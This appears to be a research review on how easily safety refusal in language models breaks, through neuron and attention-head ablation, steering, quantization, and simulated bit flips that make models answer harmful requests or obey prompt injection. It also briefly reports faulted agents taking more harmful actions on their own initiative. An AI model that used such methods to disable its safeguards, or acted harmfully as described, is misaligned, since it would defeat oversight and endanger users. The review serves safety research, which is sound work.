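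In Qwen3-4B, ablating 50 neurons, or 0.014% of the total, cut this signal by 64% on the 16 requests that the team had used to find those neurons, and by 56.6% on 200 new requests. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

The ablated model rarely complied with harmful requests, despite the large drop in its refusal signal. Liu and colleagues sorted its responses to 520 such requests. In the most common change, seen in 57% of cases, the model stopped refusing and instead engaged with the request while giving a warning. When asked for a hacking tutorial, the original model replied that it was unable to assist, while the ablated model explained that hacking is illegal and can have severe legal consequences. Neither gave instructions. Another 18% of the responses became unclear, and some of these started on a story or an article before changing course. Only three responses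 counted as compliance, and all three included disclaimers about illegality.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the 50 neurons control the form of a refusal, and that the model has a more robust underlying tendency to warn about harm. The warnings survived even when they ablated 500 neurons. In a smaller test in the same paper, ablating 50 neurons "flipped" 12 of 14 refused requests to compliance, but that test judged replies of up to 60 tokens and probably counted warnings as compliance. The larger test found harmful compliance in fewer than 1% of cases, so the smaller test on its own would wrongly suggest that ablating 50 neurons is enough to disable the model's safety training.

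Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, used more neurons and a wider range of models. They switched off 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons in eight Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On 100 harmful requests, refusals fell by more than half in six of the eight models. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-7B, from 87% to 2%, and the smallest was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 90% to 58%. In a related test, accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed within about one point of the original on average.

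Those refusal rates come from keyword matching, which showed refusals falling by an average of 54 percentage points in the Llama models and 67 in the Qwen models. Under a stricter test, in which a language model graded the answers against a written rubric for harmfulness, scores rose by an average of only 6% for Llama and 31% for Qwen. Many of the Llama responses that no longer looked like refusals evidently did not give useful answers to the harmful request.

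The keyword figures are also inconsistent. Before any change, Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of the requests in one of the paper's tests and 43% in another that used the same benchmark. Herring and colleagues attribute the difference to using fewer examples to find the neurons, but that can't affect a model with no neurons turned off. The direction of the results is probably right, since it recurs across eight models, but I wouldn't rely on the exact effect sizes.

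Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied which attention heads change when a prompt-based attack succeeds. They took eight of the heads that such attacks suppress and pushed their output away from refusal, which is a stronger intervention than switching the heads off. This raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95.0% in Llama 3 8B and 81.6% in Llama 2 7B. Intervening on about 20 random heads in each model gave rates of 4.0% and 10.2%.

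The requests may also have been easier than usual to get a model to answer. Yin and colleagues kept only requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered under some prompt-based attack. About 10,000 attack attempts yielded 176 such cases for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2. If one method can get a model to answer a request, another method probably can too. Yin and colleagues read examples of the altered models' answers and found them coherent, but left a full set of capability tests to future work.

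Yin and colleagues also found that other heads, mostly in the middle layers, kept responding to harmful content even when the model answered. Like the warnings from Qwen3-4B, this suggests that refusal can break without the model losing its information about harm.

The smallest reported set is a single neuron. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) report an average attack success rate of about 92% across seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The average was about 92% whether a language model or a separate safety classifier judged the answers.

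### What post-training changes

Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after post-training and found that all the changes above their threshold were in the attention weights, and none were in the 50 neurons they had located. If training had built refusal into those neurons, we might expect their weights to have changed the most. The researchers suggest that post-training instead sends the signal to refuse through neurons that already existed.

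Zhou and colleagues reported a seemingly conflicting result. They put the attention weights of the pretrained Llama 2 back into the chat model, and it stayed nearly as safe as before. In that model, post-training must have changed something important outside attention. The two results concern different models, so they don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to generalize about where training puts refusal.

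Herring and colleagues also ran their search on pretrained models. They found neurons in similar layers that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, but switching these off mainly changed the content of the output. They infer from this that post-training turns an existing structure into a gate for refusal. The comparison is limited because most of the pretrained models refused only 2% to 20% of the requests to begin with, which left little refusal to remove. In Qwen2.5-72B, the pretrained model that refused most, the refusal rate did fall, from 35% to 21%.

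### Why the numbers shrank

| Study | What the researchers changed | Models | How they scored refusal | Control or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Under 3% of weights, or about 2.5% of ranks | Llama 2 chat 7B and 13B | Absence of refusal phrases | Random weights, in a separate test only |
| Chen and colleagues | About 20,000 neurons (2.9–5.7%) | Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B | Model trained to rate harmfulness | Random neurons in the same layers |
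| Zhou and colleagues | One attention head (0.006% of parameters) | Llama 2 7B chat, Vicuna 7B | Check for harmful answers | All 1,024 heads, one at a time |
| Liu and colleagues | 50 neurons (0.014%) | Mainly Qwen3-4B | Scores for first words, then sorted responses | Random neurons in the same layers |
| Herring and colleagues | 0.1% of neurons | Eight Llama and Qwen chat models, 1B–72B | Refusal keywords, then a rubric | Pretrained models; steering |
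| Yin and colleagues | Eight attention heads | Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B | Attack success rate | Random heads |
| Kazemi and colleagues | One neuron | Seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, 1.7B–70B | Language-model judge and safety classifier | Erasing the refusal direction |

The numbers could have shrunk because newer models concentrate refusal in fewer places, because researchers have become better at searching, or because they have counted more responses as successes.

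More concentrated safety can't explain the largest drop in the number of weights changed, because that drop is between two studies of the same model, Llama 2 7B chat, from the same year. Wei and colleagues removed up to about 200 million weights, and Zhou and colleagues altered an attention head with roughly 400,000.

Newer models differ from one another. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, ablating the 50 highest-scoring neurons cut the refusal signal by 61% in Qwen3-4B, by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. Among the Qwen models, a related measure of concentration varied with the model's generation but did not change steadily with its size. These results don't show that refusal is becoming more concentrated over time. The zero for Gemma-2-9B is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed the relevant neurons.

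The size of the set an experiment finds depends on the search method as well as on the model. Zhou and colleagues altered three attention heads and got an attack success rate of 72%. They list a similar rate, 73%, for the earlier method of removing ranks, which by their count changed about 5% of the parameters. The best search method also varies by model. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, their search found more effective neurons than three other methods in Qwen3-4B, but in Llama-3.2-3B one of those methods cut the refusal signal by 49%, compared with 34% for theirs.

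It also depends on where the researchers stop adding neurons. On the 200 new requests, ablating 10 neurons in Qwen3-4B cut the refusal signal by 1.8%, 20 neurons by 40%, 50 by 57% and 200 by 71%. These figures have no natural cutoff that would make 50 neurons the size of the refusal mechanism. Results for very small sets also need caution, because the same search had cut the signal by 56% with 10 neurons in the comparison with rival methods.

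Another reason is that the studies changed components in different ways, and a count of components doesn't measure how much each one was changed. Wei and colleagues removed weights, Yin and colleagues pushed heads against refusal, and Zhou and colleagues got their largest effects by making a head's contribution misleading.

The keyword results from Herring and colleagues show that loose scoring has made some of the small sets look more powerful than they are. Loose scoring probably isn't the whole explanation, because the single-neuron study used a safety classifier and the 2024 studies weren't consistently stricter. Wei and colleagues, for example, reported one of the largest sets but used one of the loosest measures.

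I think better searches and stronger interventions account for most of the decline. If changing a small set of components breaks refusal, the size of that set is an upper limit on how many someone must change in that model. It doesn't measure how many take part when the model refuses normally.

### Whether different searches find the same components

If refusal depended on one small, fixed set of components, different searches should keep finding that set. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* with four published methods, including the one Wei and colleagues used for single weights. They ran each method with ten different sets of harmful requests, then divided the number of components found in all ten runs by the number found in at least one. Identical results would score 1.

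Most of the scores were between 0.28 and 0.72. They fell further when Li, Su and colleagues excluded components that also mattered for ordinary requests. For example, the score for a method that locates neurons dropped from 0.62 to 0.16 in Llama 2 7B chat. The fourth method looks for whole layers, and they couldn't reproduce its published results. They conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region that is independent of the requests used in the search.

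With ten sets, this measure can give a low score even when the sets share most of their members. Suppose 80% of every set is a common core and the other 20% appears in no other set. If each set has size 1, the core has size 0.8 and the union has size 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the score is only 0.29. A score near the bottom of the range is therefore compatible with a large common core, though it doesn't prove that there is one.

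Other researchers report more agreement. *NeST* (2026), a study of tuning selected safety neurons, found overlaps above 90% for most models when it changed the harmful requests, and an average of 76.8% when it changed the random starting point of the search. It kept the harmless requests fixed, which probably raised the overlap. It also selected neurons with a classifier, so the neurons predict harmfulness, but refusal may not depend on them. Chen and colleagues found an overlap above 95% when they repeated their safety training with different random seeds, but they didn't change the data.

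Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between kinds of harm. Li, Su and colleagues found that the weight-level methods identified more similar sets of weights when the sets of requests were closer in meaning. Liu and colleagues repeated their search using only requests about suicide, and about a third of the 50 neurons they found were not in the general set. Ablating the general set made seven responses about suicide more firmly worded.

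Low overlap could also mean that a model has several sets of components that each matter for refusal, as Yu and colleagues found in their own search. Li, Su and colleagues measured which components each search selected, but not whether removing each selection would stop the model refusing. Without that test, we can't tell whether the searches found different weak points or mostly added different irrelevant components to the same one. This matters to a developer who wants to protect refusal by guarding particular weights, because guarding one weak point leaves any others exposed.

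## Simulated bit flips, chosen and random

A bit flip is cruder than the changes researchers make in localization studies, because it can't shrink an attention head's output or push activations in a chosen direction. Researchers mostly study bit flips in simulation, by loading a model, changing some bits of its weights in software and running it. Some choose bits that will have the effect they want, while others pick bits at random to imitate accidents.

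### From image classifiers to language models

In 2019, Rakin and colleagues reduced ResNet-18, a small image classifier, to near-random accuracy by flipping as few as 13 chosen bits, as Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) recount in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*. Random flips did much less harm. The attack also worked on networks with 4-, 6- and 8-bit integer weights, even though that format limits how far one flip can move a weight. Later studies used bit flips to make a classifier mislabel particular images or respond to a hidden trigger.

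Language models have far more weights and perhaps more redundancy, which gave some reason to expect them to hold up better. Early results were mixed. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) describes two earlier attacks. One, restricted to a single kind of bit, barely affected language models, while the other badly damaged models with 8-bit weights in 3 to 10 flips.

A classifier fails mainly by giving the wrong label, but a language model can fail in several ways. It can produce nonsense, write fluently but get its facts or reasoning wrong, give one false answer chosen by an attacker while otherwise behaving normally, or stop refusing. Papers about "breaking" language models may mean any of these, and success at one is poor evidence about the others, since a model that endlessly repeats one word no longer refuses but also can't help anyone commit a crime.

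### What one flip can do

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan looked for single bit flips that would make a model collapse while keeping the changed weight within the range of the other weights in its layer. They tested seven open models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters and 16-bit weights. In every model, one flip cut accuracy on a general-knowledge test to zero, from starting scores between 53% and 77%. The questions had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero suggests that the models had stopped giving valid answers.

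This result is more surprising because the model failed even though the flipped weight's new value was restricted to one that was ordinary for its layer. A flip that made a weight enormous would be expected to ruin a model. The researchers found between 8 and 53 flips per model that were each enough to push accuracy below the level of guessing. That is few compared with the tens of billions of bits in even the smallest model, but they tested only a short list of candidates.

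Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, found that most flips chosen by existing methods do little on their own. They tested 64 flips from each of five published methods, one at a time, on each of Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. In 747 of the 960 trials, accuracy fell by less than a tenth of its original value. The results varied greatly by model and method. In Gemma, only five of 320 flips lowered accuracy by a tenth or more, whereas 62 of the 64 flips that one method chose for Mistral at least halved it. The methods were mostly designed to choose sets of bits that do damage together, so weak individual effects are not surprising.

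Some flips made a model give the same output, often a line break or a blank, to more than half of the test questions. Phrase matching would wrongly count such damage as a loss of refusal. Wang, Larson and colleagues did not measure refusal, and they used pretrained versions of the models, which rarely refuse even without flips.

*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is the single-bit study that does claim harmful output. It reports that certain single flips made Qwen and DeepSeek models produce harmful content in 91.2% of samples. But the models' average accuracy after those flips was about 5%, compared with 57% after random flips, and the paper describes the result as a comprehensive collapse. AI agents graded the outputs. The paper's most prominent example is a hostile remark about humanity in reply to an ordinary question, which doesn't involve complying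 with a harmful request. This is weak evidence that one flip can remove refusal, since it may only show that a badly damaged model sometimes produces disturbing text.

None of these three studies shows a single flip removing refusal and leaving the rest of the model intact.

### Answers an attacker chooses

More flips allow finer control. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, used fewer than 50 flips to make Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models give chosen false answers to selected questions. In their example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but answers unrelated questions correctly. They contrast this with SilentStriker, an earlier attack that makes a model's answers wrong in general but keeps them fluent so that users are less likely to notice.

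*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. An attacker might want a shopping agent to favor one brand whenever it appears in the search results, and to work normally otherwise. The attacks can target either the agent's final answer or the tool calls it makes along the way.

These experiments make it more plausible that bit flips could remove refusal, although they don't measure refusal itself. If a few dozen flips can change a model's answer to one question and leave most of its other answers unchanged, refusal might also be separable from the rest of the model's behavior.

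### Loss of refusal in ten open models

In a study first released in December 2024 and later revised, Coalson and colleagues tested this on ten open chat models from the Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Tulu 3 and Qwen2 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. After 5 to 25 chosen bit flips, the models gave harmful answers to between 80% and 98% of 159 test requests, averaging 89.6%. Accuracy on eight ordinary benchmarks fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

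Llama 2 7B answered 1.3% of the requests before any change, 62.9% after ten flips and 86.8% after 25. The last five flips added only about 5 points. Accuracy on the ordinary benchmarks fell from 52.2% to 50.3% over the 25 flips.

For comparison, Coalson and colleagues adapted the older kind of attack developed for image classifiers. Its average success rate was 22.3 points lower than the main attack's, and it reduced accuracy by 15.5 points. Even that lower success rate is probably too high, because the grading program marked many repetitive, nonsensical responses as harmful. The same program graded the main attack, so its 89.6% success rate may also be inflated, though probably by much less, because accuracy held up and the researchers found few such responses when they read the outputs.

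They also compared their attack with the weight edit from Arditi and colleagues, which erases the refusal direction. The two had similar success rates on most models. The edit changed between 0.7 billion and 23.4 billion parameters, and it cost about 2 points less accuracy than the flips did. Coalson and colleagues attribute the extra loss to concentrating the whole change in at most 25 weights. (Their analysis of activations also suggests that the flips don't work by suppressing the refusal direction.)

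Larger models were not consistently harder to break. From the smaller to the larger models in each family, the attack success rate fell slightly for Vicuna, stayed level for Llama 2, and rose for Llama 3 and Qwen2. Post-training may have mattered more. The Vicuna models, which had only supervised fine-tuning, needed 5 to 20 flips, while the others, which had more elaborate safety training, needed 13 to 25. Those ranges overlap, and the families differ in other ways, so the effect of post-training is uncertain. If the effect is real, thousands of hours of additional training might add only perhaps a dozen flips to the attack.

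### Flips found on one model and applied to another

An attacker may not have the target model's exact weights. Coalson and colleagues therefore found bit flips on one model and applied them at the same positions in another.

| Flips found on | Applied to | What the models share | Attack success | With flips found on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B before its last training stage | Tulu 3 8B | Everything before that stage | 70.4% | 86.8% |
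| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Llama 2 7B chat | Architecture and pretraining | 49.1% | 86.8% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Architecture | 19.5% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | Qwen2 7B | Type of training data and methods | 16.4% | 93.1% |

Model names are a poor guide to how well flips transfer. Flips transferred much better between Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2 chat, which had different post-training but started from the same pretrained weights, than between the two Vicuna models, which started from different pretrained models.

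Llama 2 7B answered only 1.3% of the requests before any change, so its 49.1% is clearly an effect of the flips. The two lower figures are harder to interpret because an unaltered model also answers some harmful requests, and only the rise above that rate counts as transfer. Four pairs of models are too few to show precisely how success depends on what the models share, but the results suggest that post-training leaves much of what the flips exploit where it was after pretraining. That fits the evidence from pretrained models that post-training strengthens an existing tendency to refuse.

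Damage to ordinary abilities also transfers to systems that combine the same language models with image processing. Wang, Larson and colleagues applied the flips they had tested on language models to such systems. Each of the 64 flips that one method chose on Llama 2 7B at least halved the accuracy of three of these systems, although only one of the 64 had done so in Llama 2 itself. Much of that difference probably comes from the tests. Llama 2 scored 47.1% on four-option questions, so even a fall to random guessing, which scores 25%, would be a relative drop of only 47%. The image questions were open-ended, so a damaged model could score close to zero.

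### Weights in other number formats

Coalson and colleagues' main results are for 16-bit floating-point weights. Companies often compress, or quantize, a model's weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Zahran and colleagues attacked refusal in Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3-8B with weights in several formats. Within 25 bit flips, the attack success rate exceeded 80% for 16-bit weights but stayed below 50% for 8-bit integers and below 20% for 8-bit floating-point numbers. With up to 150 flips, the rate was high for both 8-bit and 4-bit integers but stayed below 65% for 8-bit floating point.

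A low attack success rate shows only that this search did not find a better set of flips. A different search might find one, just as better searches found smaller sets of neurons. The compressed formats also gave much less protection when the flips came before compression. When Zahran and colleagues flipped bits in a 16-bit model and then compressed it to 8 bits, its attack success rate changed by less than 5 points. Compressing to 4 bits lowered the rate by 35 points on average.

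The studies of chosen flips measured different things, which makes their counts misleading if read side by side:

| Study | Chosen flips | Outcome | Tested compliance with harmful requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (2025) | Usually 1 | Collapse in accuracy | No |
| Wang, Larson and colleagues | 1 | Lower accuracy, repeated outputs | No |
| Yan and colleagues | 1 | Collapse, with some harmful text | Not separately from collapse |
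| Guo and colleagues (2026) | Under 50 | Chosen false answers | No |
| Coalson and colleagues | 5–25 | Loss of refusal, accuracy mostly kept | Yes |
| Zahran and colleagues | Up to 150 | Loss of refusal | Yes |

Destroying a model takes fewer flips than making it compliant. One flip was enough to ruin Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Coalson and colleagues needed at least 13 to remove refusal from the closely related Llama 3 models. When Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan restricted their attack to 8-bit integer weights, one flip still caused collapse in 11 of 14 tests, but Zahran and colleagues could not reliably remove refusal with 25 changes to such weights. The models and searches differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A gap in this direction makes sense because far more changes ruin a computation than alter one behavior and keep the rest.

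### Random faults

A computer can also corrupt a number by accident, for example when radiation strikes a chip. Engineers call this a soft error if it does no lasting damage to the hardware. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated such errors in a graphics processor's calculations. The stored weights stayed correct, so each fault affected only one run. Across six models with 0.1 to 3.2 billion parameters, the share of abnormal runs rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight.

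These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a run counted as abnormal if the program crashed or if even one token of the output changed. As the number of faults grew, crashes became the main problem, and a crashed program doesn't answer harmful requests. The steep rise doesn't require faults to make each other worse. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of causing an abnormal run, eight faults would cause one 85.9% of the time, almost exactly what Chai and colleagues found.

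Faults in stored weights last longer, but most of them do very little. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave each bit of a model's main 8-bit weights a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, which produced about 0.9 million to 15.7 million flips per trial, depending on the model. They ran 1,000 trials on each of four models, and between 0.1% and 3.4% of the trials ended in severe failure, meaning the model became very bad at predicting text. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, usually avoided severe failure even with more than 15 million random flips. When the flips were chosen, between 2 and 18 were enough to cause the same failure in all eight models they tested.

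In OPT-125M, a small older model, 26 of 500 random trials failed. Liu and Chen narrowed down the flips responsible in some of these trials and found single bits that could reproduce the collapse alone. Whether a random trial failed therefore depended mostly on whether it hit one of a few critical bits. If the same is true of all the failures in Qwen2.5-7B, its failure rate implies roughly 115 critical bits among about 52 billion, and one random flip would have about a 1 in 450 million chance of hitting one.

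Floating-point weights seem to be much more vulnerable to bit flips. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in models that solve mathematics problems or write code, at error rates from one bit in a trillion to one in 10,000. At low rates, most of the corrupted answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning. At higher rates in mathematics, some answers also switched languages or stopped early, and eventually the models produced nonsense. The change was abrupt in the coding tests, where all the corrupted answers were nonsense above an error rate of one in a billion.

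For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, an error rate of one in a billion means about 128 flipped bits. Liu and Chen's models usually survived millions of flips, probably because their weights were 8-bit integers, which have no exponent bits to flip. Wen and colleagues put typical error rates for data-center memory with error correction between one in a trillion and one in 100 billion. At those rates, the same 8-billion-weight model would have about one flipped bit at most. Ordinary memory errors in a data center are therefore more likely to have no visible effect, or to cause a subtle mistake, than to make a model collapse.

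None of these three studies measured refusal. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) came closer in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*. They flipped two random bits in one random weight of a model and then ran the model as an agent. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B, all released in 2026. One of their benchmarks tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads (prompt injection).

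On average, the faults barely changed how often prompt injection succeeded. Among runs in which the agent still completed its task, the success rate went from 32.7% to 32.5% in Qwen3.6, from 2.6% to 3.0% in Qwen3.8 and from 51.3% to 49.7% in Granite. But a rare fault can do harm without changing the average much. The researchers took one fault that had led to a successful injection in Qwen3.6 and tested it on the whole benchmark. It raised the injection success rate from 31% to 43%, and from 57% to 92% in the part of the benchmark that simulates a workplace chat service. The agent's task completion rate did not fall (it went from 56% to 58%).

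That result shows that an accidental fault can weaken one kind of safety behavior without an obvious loss of ability. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the team selected the fault for its bad effect. Resistance to prompt injection also differs from refusal. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction may not have noticed that the instruction didn't come from its user, and might still refuse a plainly harmful request.

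Rubey and colleagues also placed the agents in scenarios that tempt them to take harmful actions on their own initiative. Faults raised the rate of harmful actions from 33.3% to 42.2% in Qwen3.6 but slightly lowered it in the other two models. The rise in Qwen3.6 is only suggestive because the models didn't all change in the same direction. The researchers say they need more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

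### Whether refusal fails before other abilities

If refusal were unusually fragile, an untargeted disturbance should weaken it before damaging anything else. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most useful evidence in *Aligned but Fragile*, because they measured safety and ordinary ability under the same disturbances. They quantized Llama-3-8B-Instruct and separately added random noise to its weights or activations. Unlike a bit flip, these changes affect the whole model slightly. Two programs judged whether the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful.

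| Change to the model | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Attack success, HarmBench classifier | Attack success, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% |
| Light weight noise | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Heavy weight noise | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Heaviest activation noise | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% |

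Quantizing the weights to 4 bits about doubled the attack success rate by either measure and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Light noise added to the weights lowered accuracy slightly more, by 2.9 points, but raised attack success by only 4.0 or 2.7 points, depending on the measure. In this model at least, the extra loss of refusal under quantization therefore doesn't look like a by-product of general damage.

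The pattern for noise is less clear. With heavy weight noise, accuracy fell by 7.8 points, while attack success rose by 6.0 points according to one grader and 14.0 according to the other. Whether refusal or general ability suffered more depends on which grader is right. Under the heaviest activation noise, the graders disagreed by almost 40 points. The model was also much worse at predicting ordinary text at that level, so many of its answers may have been too garbled to grade reliably.

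Comparing points of accuracy with points of attack success is also imprecise, partly because guessing raises accuracy scores. Although the attack success rate doubled, the quantized model still avoided harmful answers to about 80% of the requests. Liu, Wu and colleagues report similar fragility in Qwen2 7B. Other ways of quantizing a model could give different results, but a developer can't conclude from nearly unchanged benchmark scores that a compressed model refuses as reliably as the original.

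Refusal does not always fail before a model's other abilities. Quantization can weaken refusal early, while noise weakens refusal and ability together, to degrees that depend on how researchers measure them. There is too little evidence to say whether random flips in stored weights damage refusal first, because most studies have measured only accuracy or text quality. The example from Rubey and colleagues shows that a model can selectively lose safety, but their averages suggest that this is uncommon.

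### What simulations leave out

In their main experiments, Coalson and colleagues assumed that an attacker could flip any bit they chose, as earlier studies of chosen flips had done. Real memory is less obliging. Only some cells are vulnerable, a vulnerable cell may flip in only one direction, and the attacker has to get the right weight into the right place. The 89.6% average therefore describes what a few flips can do to a model if someone manages to make them. It is not an estimate of how often an attack would succeed. (The team also ran a test on a real graphics processor, with far fewer usable bits.)

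Simulations of accidental bit flips usually assume that every bit is equally likely to fail and that bits fail independently, but a real fault may affect neighboring bits together. Rubey and colleagues flipped two bits in the same weight partly for this reason, since common error correction in graphics processors can repair one wrong bit but not two.

The Coalson study is also limited by its models, which date from 2024 or earlier. The largest has 70 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and none of them writes out its reasoning before answering. Written reasoning might not help much, because a flipped weight would disturb it along with the answer, as steering did in the DeepSeek experiments. But this is an inference from steering, which is a different kind of intervention. Rubey and colleagues tested 2026 models, but with random faults rather than flips chosen to remove refusal,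 so their results can't show whether newer models resist a deliberate attack any better.

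## Whether the sites interpretability finds are the sites where faults disable refusal

Localization studies and bit-flip studies have both stopped models from refusing by changing a very small part of them. It is tempting to conclude that they found the same weak points, but that conclusion combines three different claims:

- **The sites coincide.** The weights whose corruption disables refusal belong to the components that interpretability researchers identify as important for refusal.
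- **Interpretability makes harmful sites cheaper to find.** Someone who knows which components matter for refusal can find a damaging change with less work.
- **Refusal fails because the located mechanism fails.** A fault makes the model answer by disabling the process that normally makes it refuse.

Each claim could be true without the others. A fault might hit a located component but break refusal by producing very large values in later layers, and faults in many other places would have the same effect. Or a fault far from the located components might block their input, so that the mechanism fails even though the sites differ.

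Bit-flip studies haven't directly tested whether the sites where faults disable refusal are the ones interpretability finds, partly because, as Wang, Larson and colleagues point out, such studies have concentrated on what models output. Interpretability makes some ways of removing refusal easy, but researchers haven't shown this for bit flips. The one team that looked inside models after harmful flips found the refusal direction largely intact, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the flips disable refusal by damaging that direction.

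### Whether the sites coincide

The best evidence that the sites coincide comes from steering. In the audit by Li and colleagues, a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted its effect on attack success in five of six models, although removing the overlapping part left most of the effect in place. Steering vectors are easy to compare with the refusal direction because both are directions in activation space. The comparison is harder for a bit flip, which changes a single weight and affects activations differently depending on the input.

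Some overlaps also follow from how researchers define their terms. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), a study of rescaling weights to make models safer, counts a feed-forward neuron as a safety neuron if its output points strongly along the refusal direction. Neurons chosen this way line up with that direction by definition, so their alignment isn't independent evidence that two methods found the same mechanism.

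The available evidence on bit flips concerns broad types of weights. Coalson and colleagues found that 28.5% of the flips in their main experiments fell in the value layers of attention, which compute the information that attention heads carry between positions. One of the seven large weight matrices in each layer of Llama 2 7B computes the values, so an even spread would put about 14% of the flips there. The value layers received about twice that share, but more than 70% of the flips fell elsewhere.

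This agrees only loosely with the localization studies. Zhou and colleagues found attention heads that matter for refusal in Llama 2 7B, but that model's value layers contain more than 500 million weights, so two methods could both identify value layers without selecting the same head, let alone the same weight. The 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues located in Qwen3-4B are all in the feed-forward part of the model, so a flip in a value layer could not be at the same site. Because these results come from different models, they don't show whether the sites found by interpretability are the ones where faults disable refusal.

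### How much overlap to expect by chance

Suppose researchers made a direct comparison. They list the 50 neurons that a localization method ranks highest for refusal and the 50 neurons most affected by harmful faults, and count how many appear on both lists. Qwen3-4B has about 350,000 feed-forward neurons. If both lists were random, each neuron on one list would have a 50 in 350,000 chance of being on the other, so the average number in common would be

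50 × 50 / 350,000 ≈ 0.007.

Even one shared neuron would then occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A paper that found one could correctly report an overlap 140 times what chance predicts.

Exceeding this kind of chance overlap is too easy a test, because both methods tend to favor units that strongly influence the model's output, whatever the task. Liu and Chen traced some of the worst random faults in OPT-125M to weights that multiply one unusually large activation, which reached a magnitude of about 6 while the activations around it mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. An error of Δw in a weight that multiplies an activation x changes the output by x × Δw, so the same error changed the output about 30 times as much at the large activation as it would have at an activation of 0.2. This effect has nothing to do with refusal, because OPT-125M was never trained to refuse.

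Localization methods can have the same bias. Liu and colleagues argue that gradient-based rankings, which estimate how much a small change in each neuron would alter the output, tend to select neurons that are important for any task. Highly ranked neurons also may not promote refusal. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating the ten neurons ranked highest by the simplest gradient method made the refusal signal about 32% stronger.

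The expected overlap rises quickly if both methods choose from a smaller pool:

| Pool from which both methods draw 50 neurons | Size of pool | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 350,000 | 0.007 |
| The last fifth of the layers | 68,000 | 0.04 |
| A group of influential neurons | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| A smaller group of influential neurons | 200 | 12.5 |

The pool in the second row is realistic because all 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues located were in the last fifth of the layers. The last two rows are hypothetical. They show that two methods could share a dozen neurons, more than 1,600 times the figure for the whole model, only because both tend to select influential units.

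Complete agreement is also too much to expect, because the results of a localization search depend on how it is set up. When Liu and colleagues varied how they altered the prompts in their search, any two sets shared only 31 to 36 of their 50 neurons. When they used a different word to represent refusal, the overlap fell to about 30%. A fault search that shared 30 neurons with a localization search would be about as close to it as two versions of that search with differently altered prompts are to each other.

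### What a fair comparison would need

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) rechecked their own comparison of two methods and found that poor matching can reverse the result. They tested whether switching off sparse features (the units that a sparse autoencoder finds) removes refusal more efficiently than steering along the refusal direction. They matched the two methods by the total change each made to the activations. A response counted as a success only if a safety classifier judged it unsafe and an automatic check found it coherent.

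In the first comparison on Gemma 2 9B, switching off sparse features produced 7 to 10 percentage points more harmful answers than steering did at equal amounts of change. But the researchers had steered at every layer and switched off features at only one, so the steering was spread much more thinly. They then repeated the comparison with two stronger versions of steering. Both acted only at the layer where the features had been switched off, and one was also limited to directions that the selected features could produce.

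| Amount of change to activations | Features compared with steering at every layer | Features compared with steering at the same layer | Features compared with same-layer steering limited to the features' directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +9.4 points | −3.4 points | −0.6 points |
| Medium | +10.4 points | −5.8 points | −3.7 points |
| Large | +6.6 points | −28.6 points | −20.4 points |

A positive number means the sparse features produced more harmful answers. Against the stronger baselines, their advantage disappeared and mostly reversed (the difference of 0.6 points is within the margin of error). The original advantage came largely from where the researchers applied the steering, rather than from the features controlling refusal more precisely.

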